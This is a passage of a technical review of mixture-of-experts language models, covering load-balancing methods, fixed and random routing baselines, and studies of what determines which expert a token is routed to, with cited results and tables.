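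This is good evidence that narrow balancing suppresses differences between domains, because the compared models had the same design and training data. It is weaker evidence that experts divide the work in a way people can interpret. An expert that runs on 20% of mathematics tokens does not run on the other 80%. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at how often experts ran and did not do more rigorous tests. They did not test whether the experts that ran often on mathematics were sufficient or necessary for it.

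Wide balancing made the largest model's training steps 5.8% slower. About one percentage point came from communication. Most of the rest came from machines waiting for each other, because experts could now receive very different numbers of tokens within a micro-batch. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the global loss's weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and kept about 80% of the improvement in perplexity. A developer can therefore use wide balancing to keep all the experts trained, and add a little narrow balancing to reduce waiting.

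### Why a balanced router may ignore the subject

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They describe each hidden state in a batch as

h = μ + ξ

where μ is what all the hidden states in the batch share and ξ is what makes each one different. The differences average out to zero over the batch.

The router's score for an expert is the sum of a part that comes from μ and a part that comes from ξ. Call the first part mᵢ for expert i, and let m̄ be its average over all N experts. When all the scores are small, softmax is nearly linear. The parts that come from ξ then cancel out over the batch, and expert i's average weight is approximately

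average weight of expert i ≈ (1/N) × (1 + mᵢ − m̄)

For every expert to have the same average weight, all the mᵢ must be equal. The part the tokens share then adds the same amount to every expert's score. This changes neither the softmax weights nor the top-k selection, so the router has to choose experts using only the differences between tokens.

Suppose two tokens have hidden states (5, 1) and (5, −1), which have the component (5, 0) in common. Suppose also that the router's weights are (0.1, 0.1) for expert 1 and (0, −0.1) for expert 2.

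| Token | Scores with the original lists | Scores after equalising the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | **0.6**, −0.1 | **0.35**, 0.15 |
| (5, −1) | **0.4**, 0.1 | 0.15, **0.35** |

With the original lists, expert 1 gets both tokens, because the shared part adds 0.5 to its score and nothing to expert 2's. Changing the first number in both lists to 0.05 makes the shared part add 0.25 to each. Each expert then gets one token, and the choice of expert depends only on the second number in the hidden state.

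If a batch consists of a single code document, its tokens are all code, and a router balanced on that batch learns to ignore this. If the batch mixes code and prose, the difference between them is not shared by all the tokens, so it belongs to ξ and the router can still use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add that the shared part changes from one small batch to the next, which makes it hard for the router to find the differences that matter.

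The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats the differences between tokens as independent random noise, assumes small scores, and uses a simplified loss that compares the average weights with 1/N. It also assumes that the router is trained only to balance the load. A real router also learns from the prediction error, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect it to reduce the influence of shared information but not remove it completely.

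They looked for this effect in trained models. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, hidden states within a text become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's outputs do not become correspondingly more alike. The router responds only weakly to what the hidden states share. They found no such pattern in Arcee's Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without a balancing loss. But the two models were also trained with different optimisers, the rules that turn derivatives into changes in the weights, and Trinity's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. Isolating it would require training otherwise identical models with and without the loss.

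### Adjusting a bias instead of adding a loss

Trinity used a method that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, developed at DeepSeek. It gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it selects the top k. All the biases start at zero. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens each expert received and takes one small step:

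- If the expert received more tokens than average, its bias goes down by 0.001.
- If it received fewer, its bias goes up by 0.001.

The new biases apply to the next batch. If the program used counts from the current text, the choice of expert for a word could depend on later words, and the model could use this to predict them.

The bias affects only the selection of experts. Suppose experts 1 and 2 have scores of 0.60 and 0.50, and expert 1 has a bias of −0.15. The totals are 0.45 and 0.50, so if the layer runs only one of them, it runs expert 2. It then multiplies expert 2's output by the original score of 0.50. The method also adds no gradients to training, so it never pushes the router's learned weights directly towards equal use. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) contrasts this method, which makes one update per training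 step, with methods that solve an assignment problem at every step.

But the bias does change which experts learn from which tokens. Each expert's bias is the same for every token, so it mainly moves tokens for which two experts had similar scores. It can also cancel a preference that comes from what all tokens share. In the example with two hidden states, the shared part favours expert 1 by 0.5, and giving expert 1 a bias of −0.5 would remove this advantage without changing the router's lists. This could explain why Trinity's router shows no sign of ignoring the shared part.

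Wang, Gao and colleagues compared the method with a balancing loss of weight 0.001.

| Model size | Balancing method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Loss | 9.56 | 1.72 |
| | Bias | 9.50 | 1.04 |
| 3 billion parameters | Loss | 7.97 | 1.52 |
| | Bias | 7.92 | 1.04 |

The bias gave a much more even load and slightly better predictions than the balancing loss. However, Wang, Gao and colleagues define the loss over a single sequence but update the biases using counts from a whole batch, so some of the advantage may have come from balancing over more varied text.

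Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on narrow and wide batches. The perplexities are for their smallest model.

| Sequences balanced together | Loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 | 8.038 | 8.080 |

Balancing with a bias was much worse than balancing with a loss when batches were narrow, and slightly worse when they were wide. Avoiding a balancing loss is therefore not enough to protect the model from the effects of balancing over narrow batches. Biases that follow the contents of a few sequences can, like a loss, push tokens away from the experts that suit them.

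### Measuring specialisation against a known division

Nobody knows the ideal way to divide ordinary training data among experts, so Falke and colleagues at Amazon designed a test with a known answer. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The models had one mixture layer with 32 experts, four of which ran on each token, so each language could have its own group of four.

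For comparison, they built a router that assigned tokens by language. Assigning every token this way gave worse predictions than letting the router learn, because digits, punctuation and names appear in all the languages. The best version assigned only the half of the tokens that a classifier could most confidently link to a language and left the rest to the learned router. It beat every fully learned router they tested, so in this setting a division that people can name was also good for prediction.

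Falke and colleagues used two measures:

- *Purity.* For each expert, they found the language that supplied most of its language-specific tokens. An expert whose tokens are 90% Thai scores 0.9, and purity is the average over all experts.
- *Utilisation.* Each expert counts for its share of the tokens, up to an equal share. With four experts that receive 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, utilisation is 25 + 25 + 10 + 10 = 70%.

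The experiments covered 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and number of sequences balanced together. When each sequence was balanced separately, a weaker loss increased purity but reduced utilisation by a similar amount. Balancing over more sequences allowed the models to score well on both. Once the batch included enough sequences, the choice of method mattered little, and the balancing loss, the bias and two methods that assign tokens to experts more directly all worked well.

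Limits on expert capacity removed much of this benefit. Even if the experts are balanced over the global batch, the router sends most of a German document's tokens to the same few experts, and a strict limit then leaves many of those tokens unprocessed. With such limits, models predicted best under strong, narrow balancing, which spread each document across all the experts. The capacity limits that made GShard and Switch Transformer practical therefore favoured narrow balancing, which works against specialisation by domain.

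The test makes specialisation unusually easy, because the languages mostly use different scripts. A router could recognise Thai or Hebrew from the characters in a single token. High purity here shows that wide balancing lets experts specialise by domain, but not that routers will separate domains such as law and medicine, which share most of their words.

Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary web data, balancing the load over batches of 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 96% in all of them, but balancing over larger batches improved the predictions, especially on specialised text such as mathematics. This fits the idea that the experts had specialised more, but the evidence is indirect. They could not measure purity in these models because that requires data with known domains.

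### How far balancing limits specialisation

Balancing can conflict with specialisation because a loss that pushes tokens towards less-used experts will sometimes push them away from the experts that would handle them best. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives this conflict as one reason a stronger balancing loss can harm the main task. In Falke's test with single sequences, weaker balancing increased specialisation.

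Removing balancing altogether would usually reduce specialisation. In Shazeer's unbalanced model, most of the 256 experts added little, and an expert that rarely runs can't learn a subject. A router that sent every token to the same four experts would not divide the tokens at all. Balancing keeps enough experts in training to make a division possible, and the size of the batch used for balancing affects which divisions can last.

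The effect of balancing on specialisation in particular models is harder to determine. Qiu and colleagues suggest that narrow balancing partly explains why Mixtral shows little specialisation by domain. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest a different cause, that its experts probably started as copies of a dense model's feed-forward blocks. Neither group tested its explanation on Mixtral. Xu and colleagues find experts in a recent Qwen model that run much more often on school mathematics than on general instructions. But early and recent models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that better balancing caused this specialisation.

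Even when balance is measured over all the training data, it affects how well a subject name can describe an expert, because each expert must receive a similar number of tokens and subjects are not equally common. In a layer that runs 4 of 64 experts on each token, an equal share for one expert is 6.25% of all tokens. If law makes up 2% of the training data, an expert that ran on every law token would still need to get about two thirds of its tokens from elsewhere, so "law" would poorly describe when it runs. If code makes up 25% of the data, it could fill 16 experts completely, and people would have to look for a group of code experts or for experts in subdivisions of code.

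In practice, experts don't need to receive exactly equal loads. When Falke and colleagues divided their experts into smaller ones, the models that predicted best had lower utilisation. If this also holds for large models with many small experts, developers could relax balancing further and leave more room for experts that handle rare subjects.

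## How much of the efficiency gain depends on what the router learns

Sparse mixtures predict text better than dense models that do the same amount of computation. This may be because their routers have learned a sensible way to divide the work. Researchers can test this by replacing the learned router with a rule that ignores meaning, then retraining the model with the same experts and the same computation per token. The more the predictions worsen, the more the gain depended on what the router had learned.

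### A fixed table instead of a router

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues assigned each token in the vocabulary to a fixed expert, using a table they made before training. The context still affected the hidden state the expert received, but not which expert ran.

They trained their models on Reddit discussions, with a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens. One layer had 64 experts, so each handled about 125 vocabulary entries. Only one expert ran on each token, which kept the computation close to that of the dense model.

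| How the layer chooses an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Table that spreads common tokens evenly | 23.16 |
| Table that puts similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Table that separates similar tokens | 23.17 |
| By the previous token | 24.16 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table beat the learned router. Sending similar tokens to the same expert lost about 40% of the gain that the evenly spread table achieved, although it would make the experts' roles easiest to name. Roller and colleagues suggest that experts are most useful for making fine distinctions, and that similar tokens need separate experts because they are the hardest to tell apart.

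The assignment can't be completely arbitrary, though. When experts are chosen by position, each one receives every kind of token, and the model that used this method did no better than the dense one, despite having more than three times as many parameters. The experts also need enough training. Without a balancing loss, the learned router reached only 24.80, so keeping the experts in use mattered more here than any particular division of the tokens.

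The table's advantage depended on the set-up. With 16 experts in one layer, it matched the learned router. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the learned router did better, scoring 23.00 against the table's 23.21 (lower is better). The learned router also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,739 tokens, where the table's gain over the dense model was only about 58% of the router's.

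### Choosing experts at random every time

A random table always sends a given token to the same expert. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts*, tested routing without this consistency. In small translation models with two experts, they compared three ways of routing: a Switch router that chose an expert for each token, one that chose an expert for each sentence, and random choice. All three did about equally well, and Zuo and colleagues concluded that learned routing was no better than random routing.

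But none of these mixtures beat an ordinary transformer, so there was no efficiency gain to attribute to the router. Zuo and colleagues' own system, THOR, did beat it. THOR picks experts at random and adds a penalty to the training objective when two randomly chosen experts make different predictions. On Czech-to-English translation it scored 22.4 BLEU, compared with 20.8 without the penalty and 20.6 for Switch. Most of the improvement over Switch therefore came from training the experts to agree rather than from dividing the work among them.

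*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) tested choosing experts at random in language models where a learned router clearly helps. Each layer ran two of its eight experts on each token. The paper measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| How the layer chooses experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned router | 26.7 |
| Router with random weights that never change | 27.0 |
| New random choice every time | 34.6 |
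| No experts (dense model) | 33.6 |

Choosing experts at random every time gave worse results than a dense model, even though the mixture ran two feed-forward blocks on each token and the dense model ran only one. Each expert had to learn to handle any token, so the extra parameters were of little use.

The router with fixed random weights kept about 96% of the gain over the dense model. The division of tokens may still be meaningful, because training changes the hidden states that the router scores, so the earlier layers can learn to send a token to a suitable expert. Mohamud and colleagues also removed the router's weights altogether, using the last eight numbers of each hidden state as the scores, and got a perplexity of 27.4. A model can therefore learn how to divide tokens without learning any router weights.

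The learned router might have done better with load balancing, which these models lacked. Averaged over layers, its busiest expert received 45% of all assignments, and the maximum possible was 50%.

### Forcing the experts to take equal shares

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) keeps the learned scores but gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens during training. Among the assignments that do this, it picks the one with the highest total score, so a token does not always go to its highest-scoring expert.

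Suppose token A scores 0.9 with expert 1 and 0.8 with expert 2, while token B scores 0.7 and 0.1. Both tokens score higher with expert 1, but each expert can take only one token. Sending A to expert 1 and B to expert 2 gives a total of 1.0, and the reverse gives 1.5, so the program sends A to expert 2.

After about two and a half days on 128 GPUs, the BASE model predicted text about as well as a mixture that ran two experts per token, and better than Switch. Each expert receives an equal share of the tokens, and the scores determine which ones. The program also shuffles tokens between machines before assigning them to help experts specialise by domain, because the tokens on one machine often come from the same document.

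Lewis and colleagues found that the learned assignments depended mostly on "fairly superficial signals" and suggested that simpler methods might work. Roller and colleagues then replaced the assignment in a 4.5-billion-parameter BASE model with a fixed table and changed nothing else. The model with the table predicted better throughout training and completed about 11% more updates per second.

### Comparing routing methods at many sizes

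A comparison at a single size can mislead, because one method may improve faster than another as models grow. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts per layer. Experts replaced every other feed-forward block, and one expert ran on each token. They compared three methods:

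- *S-BASE* uses learned scores and a faster, approximate version of BASE's equal assignment.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains the router to repeat choices that led to better predictions than expected.
- *A fixed rule* divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick the expert.

All three beat dense models at every size. S-BASE did best overall, followed by reinforcement learning and then the fixed rule. For each model size, Clark and colleagues fitted the formula

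log L = b log E + constant

where L is the loss and E is the number of experts. Doubling the number of experts multiplies the loss by 2ᵇ. The table converts their values of b into the percentage by which each doubling lowers the loss.

| Active parameters | S-BASE | Reinforcement learning | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 130 million | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

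The fixed rule achieved almost nine tenths of S-BASE's improvement per doubling in the smallest models and about four fifths in the largest. These figures slightly overstate how well the fixed rule did, because it gained less from the first few experts than the formula implies.

The advantage of learning came from making a new choice at each layer. The fixed rule did about as well as S-BASE when only one layer had experts, and also when Clark and colleagues made S-BASE reuse the first routed layer's choices in all later layers. A learned router can use contextual information from earlier layers, while a fixed rule always depends on the original token. This could also explain why Roller's learned router did better than the table when five layers had experts.

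Clark and colleagues' formulas predict that adding experts would stop helping at 937 billion active parameters with S-BASE and at 83 billion with the fixed rule, but Fedus and colleagues note in their review that these predictions depend on how long the models trained. Every model in the comparison trained on 130 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 250 times as many.

### What a meaningless rule says about a learned router

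In these experiments, arbitrary but consistent routing rules kept most of the efficiency gain and sometimes exceeded it. A mixture's efficiency is therefore weak evidence that its experts divide the work in a way people could describe. Good predictions would be strong evidence only if a model without such a division would probably predict worse.

Learned routers may still find a meaningful division. Two models can predict equally well while dividing tokens in different ways, and part of the gain in Clark's results remains attributable to learned routing. Researchers have to study a learned router's choices directly to find out what it responds to.

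The fixed table also shows that routing can be predictable without revealing much about the task. Its assignments are the same in every document, but an expert with 125 unrelated vocabulary entries will run on contracts, recipes and computer code alike. Even a complete record of which experts ran would mainly reveal something about the words in a text.

### Models with many small experts

Roller's and Clark's models ran one large expert on each token, while most current models run several small ones. The first layers of *DeepSeek-V4* use a fixed rule to assign tokens to experts, where DeepSeek-V3 had dense blocks. The developers evidently consider an arbitrary assignment good enough in those layers, but not in the later ones.

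*CIPHER-MoE* (2026) fine-tunes DeepSeek-V4-Flash on operations research problems and compares ordinary routing with a fixed rule based on a token's position. The fixed rule lowered all four reported scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. But the experts had already learned their roles under ordinary routing, so the experiment measures how much scores drop when a rule overrides an existing division of work. A model trained with a fixed rule from the start might have developed different experts.

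*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tests routers inside four trained models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The researchers kept each model fixed, tried other sets of experts that needed the same computation for a given token, and measured the probability the model assigned to the next token in a correct solution with each set. The router chose well when the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, better sets existed, but the router's scores did not help identify them.

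Some of these better sets of experts may be impossible to find in advance, because the researchers used the correct next token to identify them. When Roller and colleagues chose each expert according to the next token, perplexity fell to 1.97, because the choice of expert revealed most of the answer. But at least some of the routing errors seem avoidable, since retraining only the last layer's router shifted Qwen3's and gpt-oss-20b's results on competition mathematics.

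### When a meaningful division helps

A random table may do well partly because the learned routers it is compared with often choose badly. Roller and colleagues themselves suggest that none of the routers available in 2021 worked particularly well. A better way of dividing inputs among the experts could still bring a larger gain than either a random table or those learned routers.

Falke and colleagues found such a division in their multilingual test, where assigning about half the tokens by language beat every learned router. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel had already reported in 2022 that learned routing can do worse than routing by known labels, but good labels are much harder to find for ordinary text.

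Improving the router can also help without labels. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) score each expert by how much better it matches a token than it matches a running average of the layer's hidden states, which reduces the influence of what all tokens share. The resulting division of tokens among experts followed linguistic structure more closely than ordinary top-k routing did. Average accuracy on nine reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.67 to 1.77 points, with 2.6% more computation per token. A division that follows linguistic structure may still split up the tasks people care about, as routing by last letter did in the earlier example.

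Theory also suggests that meaningful divisions can help. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 result by Zixiang Chen and colleagues on classification problems whose inputs form clusters. A router can learn to recognise the clusters and divide the problem among small experts, which together can learn problems that a single expert struggles with. The languages in Falke's test are similar to such clusters.

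Nguyen and colleagues' own theory is about when training can recover the true experts that generated a set of data. They assume that the number of experts is known and that random noise is added to the experts' answers, as in the 1991 mixture of Gaussians. Suppose two true experts would answer 2.9 and 3.1, and each is equally likely to produce the answer. If the noise has a typical size of 1, the answers look almost the same as those from two experts that would both answer 3.0. A fitted mixture can therefore predict well while getting the individual experts wrong.

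For K experts running together, with K at least 2, their upper bound on the error in the recovered experts grows in proportion to

Δ^−(2K−2) × √(log n / n)

where Δ is the smallest difference between any two true experts and n is the number of examples. Halving Δ makes the bound 4 times as large when two experts run together and 16,384 times as large when eight do. The bound on the error in the mixture's predictions doesn't depend on Δ at all. When only one expert runs, Δ also drops out of the bound for the expert that the router selects.

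In Nguyen and colleagues' theory, running fewer experts at once can therefore make the true ones easier to recover, at least on the inputs where they run. The theory does not cover how well language models predict text. It also assumes that true experts exist, which nobody has established for language.

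## What decides which expert a token goes to in trained language models

To find out what a trained router's choices depend on, researchers have recorded those choices and looked for patterns. Replacing the router with an arbitrary rule shows only how much the choices matter for prediction. The researchers usually found patterns, but rarely the division by subject that the word "expert" suggests. In a model's first layers, the choice depends mainly on the token itself. In later layers it depends more on context, and a typical expert handles several kinds of text that have little in common.

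### What the early reports measured

Shazeer and colleagues examined a layer with 2,048 experts in a network that translated English into French. They ranked the inputs in one training batch by the weight the router gave to an expert, then looked at the words around the top inputs. One expert's top inputs were nearly all the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "taken a leading", where it introduces something important. Another's were words about research and innovation, and a third's were words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly".

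The published lists cover only a few of the experts, and a list of top inputs doesn't show what else an expert handles. The expert for "a" may also have received many unrelated words with slightly lower weights.

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a Google model with two halves, an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. Its developers looked at which tokens the router sent to each expert. Some encoder experts mostly received punctuation, while others received numbers, proper names, verbs or colours. The decoder experts showed much less specialisation. Fedus and colleagues caution that when no specialisation is visible, the patterns may be hard to see, or there may be no useful ones.

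A version of the model trained on several languages had no experts that specialized in particular languages. A single expert received both the English "for" and the French "pour". The developers blame load balancing, which they applied separately to each group of two to four sequences, and a group contained at most a few languages. Balancing over the whole batch usually made their models worse, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found three years later.

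Jiang and colleagues checked whether Mixtral's experts specialized by subject. They counted how often each expert ran in the first, sixteenth and last layers on text from different parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection. Each expert's share was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. The choice of expert depended more on the form of the text than on its topic. For example, the tokens that indent Python code always went to the same experts.

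Neighbouring tokens also shared experts more often than by chance. In arXiv papers, the router's first choice was the same for consecutive tokens 14.0% of the time in the first layer, 27.9% in the sixteenth and 22.7% in the last, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words in the same context, so this suggests that routers in the middle of the model respond to more than the word itself.

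*OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model of the same name with 32 experts per layer. It reports what share of tokens each expert received from different sources, languages, tasks and positions in a text. Most experts received similar shares from every source, and tokens from programming languages as different as Java and Assembly went to much the same experts. Human languages differed more: a large share of Japanese and Korean tokens went to one expert, while a large share of tokens in the two written forms of Chinese went to two others.

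The clearest pattern was that a token went to the same few experts in different contexts. The piece "ed" did so whether it came from "preferred" or "led", and "an" did so whether it was a word of its own or the start of "another". Words with similar grammatical roles also went to the same experts. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the most common tokens for one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" for another.

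An expert can seem to specialise in a subject when it really handles a few symbols that are common in that subject. One OpenMoE expert received more code and mathematics than the other experts, but its most common tokens included "=" and the line break, which appear often in both.

Some models differ from Mixtral and OpenMoE. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open model with 64 experts per layer, as evidence that text from different domains can use markedly different experts. *OLMoE* analyses specialisation by domain and by vocabulary separately. Both analyses are necessary because differences in expert use between domains could come entirely from the words they use.

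### A linear router follows the hidden state

A router multiplies one list of numbers per expert with the token's hidden state, so it can respond only to what the hidden state contains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick work out what follows from this. Let P be the matrix that holds all the router's lists, and let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden states of two tokens. The difference between their scores is

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

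Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores, whatever they are about. The paper turns this into a bound:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

Here Π keeps only the main directions of the hidden states, the ones along which they are largest, and I − Π keeps the rest. The distance between the two tokens' scores is at most the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the router's greatest sensitivity to those directions, plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the hidden states lie mostly along the main directions. A simpler bound, ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖, also holds but is much looser, because it allows for directions that real text hardly uses.

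The four-expert router from the first section shows what the bound implies. Its lists are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 1), and it sends each token to two experts.

| Hidden state | Scores of experts 1 to 4 | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| (6, 5) | 6, 5, −4, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| (3, 1.1) | 3, 1.1, 0.8, −1.9 | 1 and 2 |
| (3, 0.9) | 3, 0.9, 1.2, −2.1 | 1 and 3 |

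The hidden states (2, 1) and (6, 5) are far apart but use the same experts, so sharing an expert doesn't mean that two tokens are alike. The states (3, 1.1) and (3, 0.9) are close together and get similar scores, but the small difference replaces expert 2 with expert 3. The bound applies to scores, so it doesn't determine which experts run when two scores are nearly tied.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the hidden states and scores of every pair of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts, using the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. In their abstract, they call similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results support only the claim that they are sufficient.

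They found the same pattern when they compared whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Two texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than two from the same collection, and so used less similar experts. The experts used can therefore differ by domain even if no router has learned to recognise domains.

A model built by Mohamud and colleagues supports this account. It had no router weights and took its scores straight from the hidden state, but its experts still received recognisable groups of tokens, including punctuation, function words, numbers and pieces that begin words. The groups were noisy in the early layers and more consistent from the middle layers on.

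### One word in two contexts

If a token's hidden state determines its experts, the same word should go to different experts in different contexts, except in the first layers, where its hidden state contains little context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this in gpt-oss-20b by placing the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. They found a similar result for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts.

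This contradicts OpenMoE's finding that context hardly matters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that OpenMoE had not been trained for long enough. But *OpenMoE* reports the same pattern in DeepSeekMoE, which was trained on about twice as many tokens. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) suggests another explanation, that OpenMoE's developers did not analyse the layers separately. They mostly showed results for a single layer, but they report seeing no significant differences between layers.

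The choice of test words may also affect the results. "Ed" and "an" each serve much the same grammatical function in any sentence, while "apple" can be a fruit in a recipe and a variable in a program.

The layer-wise study supports a mixture of the two views. It compared the experts chosen for different tokens in pieces of code that began the same way. It measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of experts two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical sets score 1. Different tokens had a similarity of about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.22 in a middle layer, where it was 14 times the level expected by chance. Sharing a context therefore made different tokens use more of the same experts, mainly in the middle of the model.

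In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how well the token alone predicts whether an expert is used. They scored predictions with F1, which is high only if a prediction catches most of the tokens an expert receives and few others, and is 1 for a perfect prediction. In gpt-oss-20b, the token alone scored 0.47 in layer 4, 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20. Adding the previous token raised the layer 12 score only to 0.36. In the eleventh layer of OLMoE, the token alone scored 0.56. Routers therefore do tend to choose experts by token identity, but the strength of this tendency varies between models and layers, and in gpt-oss-20b something other than the token's identity must determine most of the choice.

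### The same problem with different experts

Context includes much more than the subject of a text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems, and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used on each solution. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing, then compared these sets.

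Solutions to the same problem by different models had a Jaccard similarity of only about 60%, which means that sets of equal size shared about three quarters of their experts. Solutions by one model to different problems overlapped about as much. The overlap was much higher when the same model solved the same problem twice.

The model that wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. This makes it unlikely that an expert for, say, combinatorics runs whenever any model solves a combinatorics problem. The problem may still affect routing, though. To find out, the researchers would also need to measure the overlap between different models solving different problems. An overlap well below 60% would show that the problem affects routing.

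Routing can also change between reading a question and answering it. A model called Ling-mini used nearly the same experts to read paired questions that differed in topic, style or language. When it answered them, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and which would happen was not predictable from the prompts.

The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect this is because the model begins every answer with similar formatting. Its last layers would already be preparing those first tokens as it finishes reading, which would make their hidden states similar whatever the text is about. They did not find a comparable effect in a model that answers without a reasoning stage. Anyone using routing to track what the model is doing therefore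 needs to record it during the answer as well as the prompt.

### A committee that serves every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for groups of experts that run regardless of subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, the humanities, and business and law. For every question, they recorded the weight the router gave to each expert. They averaged these weights over each domain, selected as many of the highest-weighted experts as the model runs on one token, and compared the resulting sets across domains. The last column is calculated for randomly chosen sets of the same size.

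| Model | Experts per layer | Run per token | Average similarity between domains | Lowest similarity | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

When eight experts run, a similarity of 0.87 means that two domains share more than seven of them on average. Wang, Xu and colleagues call a smaller core of these shared experts the standing committee. To find it, they took the experts that were among the top experts in more than 80% of the domains, then selected those with a high average rank and little variation between domains. Each layer's committee had between one and five members, and the strongest received about 70% of the router's weight.

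Committee members often received function words, such as "the" and "in", and words that frame a question, such as "what" and "suppose". Specialist terms were spread across many other experts, depending on context. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while the remaining experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee even though its two shared experts were meant to take over common work.

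However, the method makes a high overlap likely because it records the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, and at that point the model has to produce the same kind of answer in every domain. If the hidden state determines the experts, similar endings should lead to similar experts, even if the earlier tokens about chemistry and law went to different ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick raise the related concern that such committees may reflect sentence structure that the test questions share, and they note that MMLU questions are usually shorter than 100 tokens.

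Load balancing is another reason to doubt that committees of experts dominate ordinary text. In the eleventh layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, three of the 64 experts received 61% of the weight, 13 times an equal share. Balancing during training should prevent such a concentration over all tokens, but it can still happen at one position in a text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of the exam format by repeating the analysis on 1,000 web texts, but only for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Web text has no subject labels, so they grouped the texts by language (European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other). The committees again had between one and four members, which received from 12% to 66% of the weight. The researchers take this as evidence that standing committees do not depend on the benchmark.

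But most of the members were different. Of the 28 committee members that the web-text analysis identifies across 14 layers, only 8 also belong to the same layer's committee on MMLU. About one would match by chance, so some experts do serve both kinds of text. This supports the claim that a few experts dominate at a given point in a text, but which experts dominate depends heavily on the kind of text.

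The committee's membership also depends on how many experts run per token. When OLMoE ran six instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained on the committee. With 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

There is better evidence that some experts are generalists. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) averaged routing over whole questions and answers in two larger models. To find experts tied to individual facts, they first excluded the about 5% of experts that ranked near the top for many unrelated questions. A model can have such generalists and still divide the rest of its work among specialists.

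### Experts with several unrelated roles

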